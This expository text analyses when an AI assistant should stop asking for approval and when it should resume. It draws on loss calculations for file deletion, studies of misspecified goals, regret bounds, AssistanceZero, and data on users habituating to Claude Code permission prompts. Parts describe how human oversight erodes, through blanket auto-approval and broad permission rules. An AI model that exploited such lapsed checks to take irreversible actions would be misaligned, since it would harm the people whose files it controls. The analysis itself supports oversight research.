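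The assistant can also repeat questions that the person answered before they had much experience. Suppose someone approved permanent deletion on the first day, and there is a 10% chance that they would now choose an archive. Under the earlier rule, asking again before another permanent deletion is worth 0.1 × 60 = 6. If they could correct the deletion with a loss of 3, asking again would be worth only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The assistant should therefore repeat only the questions whose answers still authorise permanent actions. This recommendation is based on theory about people who are still learning, not on trials of repeated questions.

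The assistant could also give early feedback less weight. For example, if an order would normally multiply the odds of a goal by nine, giving it half weight multiplies them by three, so a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Chan and colleagues in which the assistant chose between acting and letting the person act. The trained assistants first tried options at random so that the person could see the results, then watched what the person chose, and then acted on those choices. They paid little attention to the person's choices until the person had some experience with the options.

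An assistant can reasonably try every option first when sorting files, but not when deleting them. Giving early feedback less weight is also risky, because a person may give most of their feedback in the first week. If they said "never delete contracts" on the first day, the assistant should follow that until they withdraw it. Early praise is safer to discount, particularly when it came just after the assistant had done something worse.

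## Deciding when to check less

A cautious assistant should ask less as it learns, but it learns about some actions sooner than others. After a month of tidying folders, it may know how the person likes files sorted but not what they want done with contracts. The early period therefore ends at different times for different kinds of action, and the assistant needs a separate record for each.

How long the period lasts also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the assistant starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n correct actions of one kind and no mistakes, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(n + 2). As before, a question counts as a loss of 1, a wrong correctable deletion as 3 and a wrong permanent deletion as 60. The assistant can stop asking once the expected loss from a mistake falls below 1, the loss from asking. This takes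 two successes for correctable deletions, when the expected loss is 3/4, and 59 for permanent deletions, when it is 60/61.

These counts are reliable only if the cases are alike and someone would have noticed a mistake. Success at deleting old newsletter drafts is weak evidence that the assistant can safely delete old contract drafts, so it should count the two separately.

### A narrow belief

A belief close to certainty is the most obvious sign that learning is over, but it can be wrong because it only compares the goals on the designer's list. Suppose the person wants to keep any draft that a colleague is editing, and the list contains only "delete" and "archive". The person moves three drafts from the archive back to the folder. Someone who wants the drafts archived would make each move one time in 100, and someone who wants them deleted would make it one time in 1,000. If the assistant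 starts from even odds, the three moves raise its belief in "archive" to 0.999, even though someone with that goal would make all three moves only one time in a million.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues propose that a robot should also estimate whether any of its goals explains what the person does. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. Most methods fix in advance the constant, β, that sets how closely people follow their goals. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β together with the goal. If no goal fits, β comes out low, as if the person were acting at random.

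In the folder example, suppose the person could do any of 20 things at each step. Someone acting at random would move a draft back one time in 20, so the three moves are 125 times as likely if the person is acting at random as they are if the goal is "archive". An assistant that considered this possibility would conclude that it didn't understand the person. It should then ask an open question, because a choice between "delete" and "archive" can't reveal the missing goal.

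The check can fail when a goal on the list fits fairly well, because the robot then mistakes an unlisted wish for a little noise in the person's movements. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with a richer list, since some goal will fit almost any single input. The robot would need a lot of varied input to detect that no one goal fits all of it. The researchers tested the method on a robot arm with few features, a much simpler case than an office.

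Even with the right list, someone has to decide how narrow a belief is narrow enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for a robot that learns from demonstrations:

1. The robot draws many reward functions from its belief.
2. It works out its regret under each one, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random.
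3. It finds a level that, for example, 95% of the regrets should fall below. To allow for the limited number of draws, it picks a higher result than the simple ranking suggests. With 100 draws, it uses about the 99th-lowest regret instead of the 95th.
4. If that level is below a limit the person has set, it stops asking for demonstrations.

In a small grid world, the bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and was almost never lower than the true regret. However, a 95% bound does not account for how large the regret is in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assistant is 96% sure that the person wants deletion, the bound on its regret for deleting is zero, given enough draws, so the assistant stops asking. Its average loss from deleting permanently is still 0.04 × 60 = 2.4, which is more than it would lose by asking a question.

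Trinh and colleagues compare their rule with two simpler ones. In one, the robot stops when its policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, which can also happen because the person keeps demonstrating the same thing. In the other, the robot stops when it correctly predicts demonstrations it had set aside.

### Accepted actions and correct predictions

How long a run of accepted actions is depends on what counts as acceptance. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they followed about 46% of their prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. An assistant that counted every uninterrupted turn as a success would miss most of these objections.

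A rejection can also mislead an assistant about what a person wants. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), an assistant gives advice and the person decides whether to take it. The person is modeled as first picking their own best option, then switching to the advice with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to them. With one setting of this model, they accept advice that looks better by 2 about 88% of the time. If they misunderstand the problem and the same advice looks worse by 1, they accept it only 27% of the time. An assistant that treats every refusal as a preference would mistake the misunderstanding for what the person wants. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, assistants that also estimated people's biases did better than those that ignored them.

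Predicting the person's answer is a harder test, provided the assistant records its prediction before it asks. The test works only if the person gives their answers some thought. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an assistant that always predicted "approve" would nearly always be right, even if it had learned nothing about them. The assistant could instead show two versions of the tidied folder, in random order, and predict which one the person will choose.

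A perfect record can also be luck. An assistant that is wrong one time in twenty still has about a 5% chance of making 59 correct predictions in a row, and its average loss from permanent deletions would be 3. The predictions should also include unusual folders, since accuracy on easy folders is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest.

### When another question would add little

The expected gain from another question is in principle the best of these signals, because it accounts for both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. REVOIR, the question-asking method described earlier, uses it to decide when to act. But the assistant calculates this gain from its belief, so any error in the list of goals carries over into the result. If "archive" has reached a probability of 0.999 for the wrong reason, every further question about archiving or deleting will look worthless.

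The gain from asking can also be low because the person approves everything without reading it. That is a reason to stop asking that person, but it doesn't justify permanently deleting anything. The assistant should move items to the bin instead, or find someone who will review the request.

A builder can have the assistant ask less once it expects to gain little from asking, unless its best guess at the person's goal explains their recent behaviour badly or its recorded predictions are often wrong. Even after it stops routine checks, the assistant should ask about a small random sample of cases, because otherwise it can't find out that it has become wrong.

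### How fast an assistant can learn

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove regret bounds that show how quickly a person and an assistant can learn to work together over T rounds. Each round is a short assistance game in which the person acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

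With general-purpose learning methods, total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and constants. If the person and the assistant start with a shared code, it grows in proportion to the square root of T. The code lets the person communicate a change of policy through a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. In an office, they might agree on a phrase, such as "new rule", that the assistant always treats as an instruction about future requests.

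Dividing by T gives the bound on the average loss per round, which shrinks as T^(−1/4) in the first case and T^(−1/2) in the second:

| To reduce the bound on average loss to | Rounds needed without a code | Rounds needed with a code |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 16 times as many | 4 times as many |
| One quarter | 256 times as many | 16 times as many |
| One tenth | 10,000 times as many | 100 times as many |

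If an assistant reaches a certain bound after 30 daily requests, halving that bound takes 480 requests without a code and 120 with one. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real assistant may learn much faster.

The proof also gives a reason to let an assistant keep learning even after it seems to have learned what the person wants. The proof works best when the person changes policy rarely and the assistant can follow each change. The assistant has a separate learner for each action the person might take, and every learner keeps adjusting.

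The model leaves out most of what makes the early period dangerous. Its rewards can't fall below a fixed minimum, and a loss in one round doesn't affect the next. Rescaling the folder table to run from 0 to 1 gives 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong deletion. If 80% of requests call for deletion, an assistant that always deletes averages 0.8. That is above 63% of the best possible score, so the assistant has no regret by this measure, even though it deletes drafts the person wanted in one request out of five.

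The person also has to run a prescribed learning algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the file assistant may get no feedback until March. Preferences can change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed before the start. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can react to what the two players do, regret against the full value of the best pair can grow in proportion to T, so average regret per round doesn't shrink. The restriction to a fixed sequence matters because early mistakes can change what people ask for later.

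### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the Minecraft house-builder described earlier, which decides when to help without a separate rule for ending the early period. Its world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, and only the person sees the plan. There are about 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

The system, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The system then simulates possible sequences of actions and averages the reward over its predictions. A wrong block loses as much reward as a right one gains, so, ignoring effects on later steps, placing a block is worthwhile once it is more likely to be right than wrong.

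The assistant can start checking less at different times for different parts of the house. Digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a lot. The assistant can therefore start digging while still waiting to see what the person wants on the roof.

A standard learning method, PPO, did badly at the same task. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break a block were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it built only about 7% of the house, against 27% for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their system with one trained to predict people's building actions, much like code autocomplete, and a version of that system fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper. With a simulated person, the results were:

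| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict people | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with three helpers, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

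This is good evidence that an assistant can learn when to act, even with an enormous number of possible goals. But the assistant learned by trial and error in simulation, with a model of people based on 18 recorded building sessions. Assistants trained with models of near-perfect builders did worst. Any wrong block could also be removed. If the game had permanent deletion, someone would have to give a system trained this way a reward that reflected the harm.

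### What users do as they gain experience

People also decide for themselves when to check less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how checking changed among Claude Code users while the product asked them by default to approve each action. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects.

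| | Early on | With experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |
| Reviews that approved an AI agent's code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Anthropic interprets its figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, but a simpler explanation is also possible, because someone who approves everything automatically can no longer reject an action at a prompt, and interrupting is the main way left to object. People who didn't trust the product may also have left before they reached hundreds of sessions.

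Yu and colleagues lean towards habit as the explanation. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approval of human-written code from the same projects fell over the same months. The size of the agents' submissions stayed about the same. But the agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, and better code would also deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Without a measure of code quality, the study can't separate the two explanations.

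*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they give AI agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If developers gave agents more freedom because of the agents' record on each kind of work, autonomy should vary much more between activities. The remaining 70.3% could include individual judgments about particular activities, so the survey doesn't rule out this explanation. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way.

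Users can also permit far more than they have checked. According to Anthropic, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Even after approving twenty harmless scripts, a user knows little about what the next one will do.

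The evidence for habit is strongest for individual permission prompts, where testers missed most of the dangerous commands and missed more as sessions went on. Both explanations remain plausible for longer-term changes in how people supervise agents. An assistant shouldn't treat a new, wider permission as proof that it understands the person. It still has to judge whether the person wants a particular action, even when that action is allowed.

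### A scorecard for the early period

Judging an assistant requires looking at the whole early period, including what the assistant can still do once it knows the goal. The table below scores two invented assistants on the same 100 requests, using the values in the original folder table and subtracting 1 for each question. After those requests, the person explains fully what they want, and each assistant handles ten more, worth up to 100 in total.

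| Measure | Timid assistant (invented) | Hasty assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses while learning | 220 | 182 |
| Irreversible errors | 0 | 3 |
| Questions asked | 100 | 2 |
| Needless delays | 75 | 0 |
| Result after correction | 90 | 70 |

The timid assistant asks before every action. Twelve of its questions go unanswered, so those folders stay untidy, and its loss is 100 × 1 + 12 × 10 = 220. The hasty assistant asks twice and wrongly deletes drafts on three requests, for a loss of 2 × 1 + 3 × 60 = 182. After the correction, the timid assistant does everything right but still asks each time. The hasty one no longer makes mistakes, but three of the ten requests need drafts it deleted.

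Even with the last ten requests included, the hasty assistant has a smaller total loss (212) than the timid one (230). Three more requests for the missing drafts would make the hasty assistant's loss larger. A builder can also change a setting to make the timid assistant ask less, but can't recover the drafts by changing a setting.

A delay counts as needless if, given what the assistant knew at the time, acting would have been at least as good as waiting. Judging by hindsight would count every question whose answer confirmed the assistant's guess as a needless delay, including questions that were worth asking. A score of zero irreversible errors in testing also doesn't prove that the assistant never makes them. An assistant that made such an error on 3% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 without one. The scorecard should therefore have separate entries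 for permanent actions, with enough tests of each kind to estimate the error rate reliably.

### When to become cautious again

An assistant that has stopped checking should start again when its evidence no longer fits the situation. The clearest case is a new task. Its record with newsletters doesn't apply to its first folder of contracts, so it should return to the checks it used at the start.

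A changed goal is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a person wants old drafts deleted, and the person then moves to another team. The assistant estimates a 10% chance that the person's wishes have changed, in which case its confidence would return to the original 80%. Its new confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 97%. That is below the 98% it needs for permanent deletion but far above the 67% it needs to move drafts to the bin, where they can be recovered. It should therefore ask before the next permanent deletion but keep using the bin without asking.

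A surprising correction could be a slip, a change of mind or a sign that the assistant's list of the person's possible goals is incomplete. The assistant should ask which it is before taking any permanent action of that kind. If no goal on the list explains the correction, the problem may affect every action that relies on the list, and the assistant should resume checking before all of them.

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code has a simple version of such a trigger. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user. A file assistant could count the person's corrections in the same way. It should also explain what has changed, so the person has a reason to read the new requests.

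An assistant can use users' past corrections to decide where to add checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, some developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked. Of these, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the other developers. Of all the developers surveyed, 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous.

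After a surprising correction, the assistant can suggest actions and leave the person to carry them out, as in De Peuter and Kaski's model, rather than ask about everything again. A file assistant, for example, could go back to suggesting deletions but keep sorting files on its own. In their simulations, an assistant that could also act for itself did better than one that only advised, but it gave up some of the safety that comes from leaving the decision to the person.
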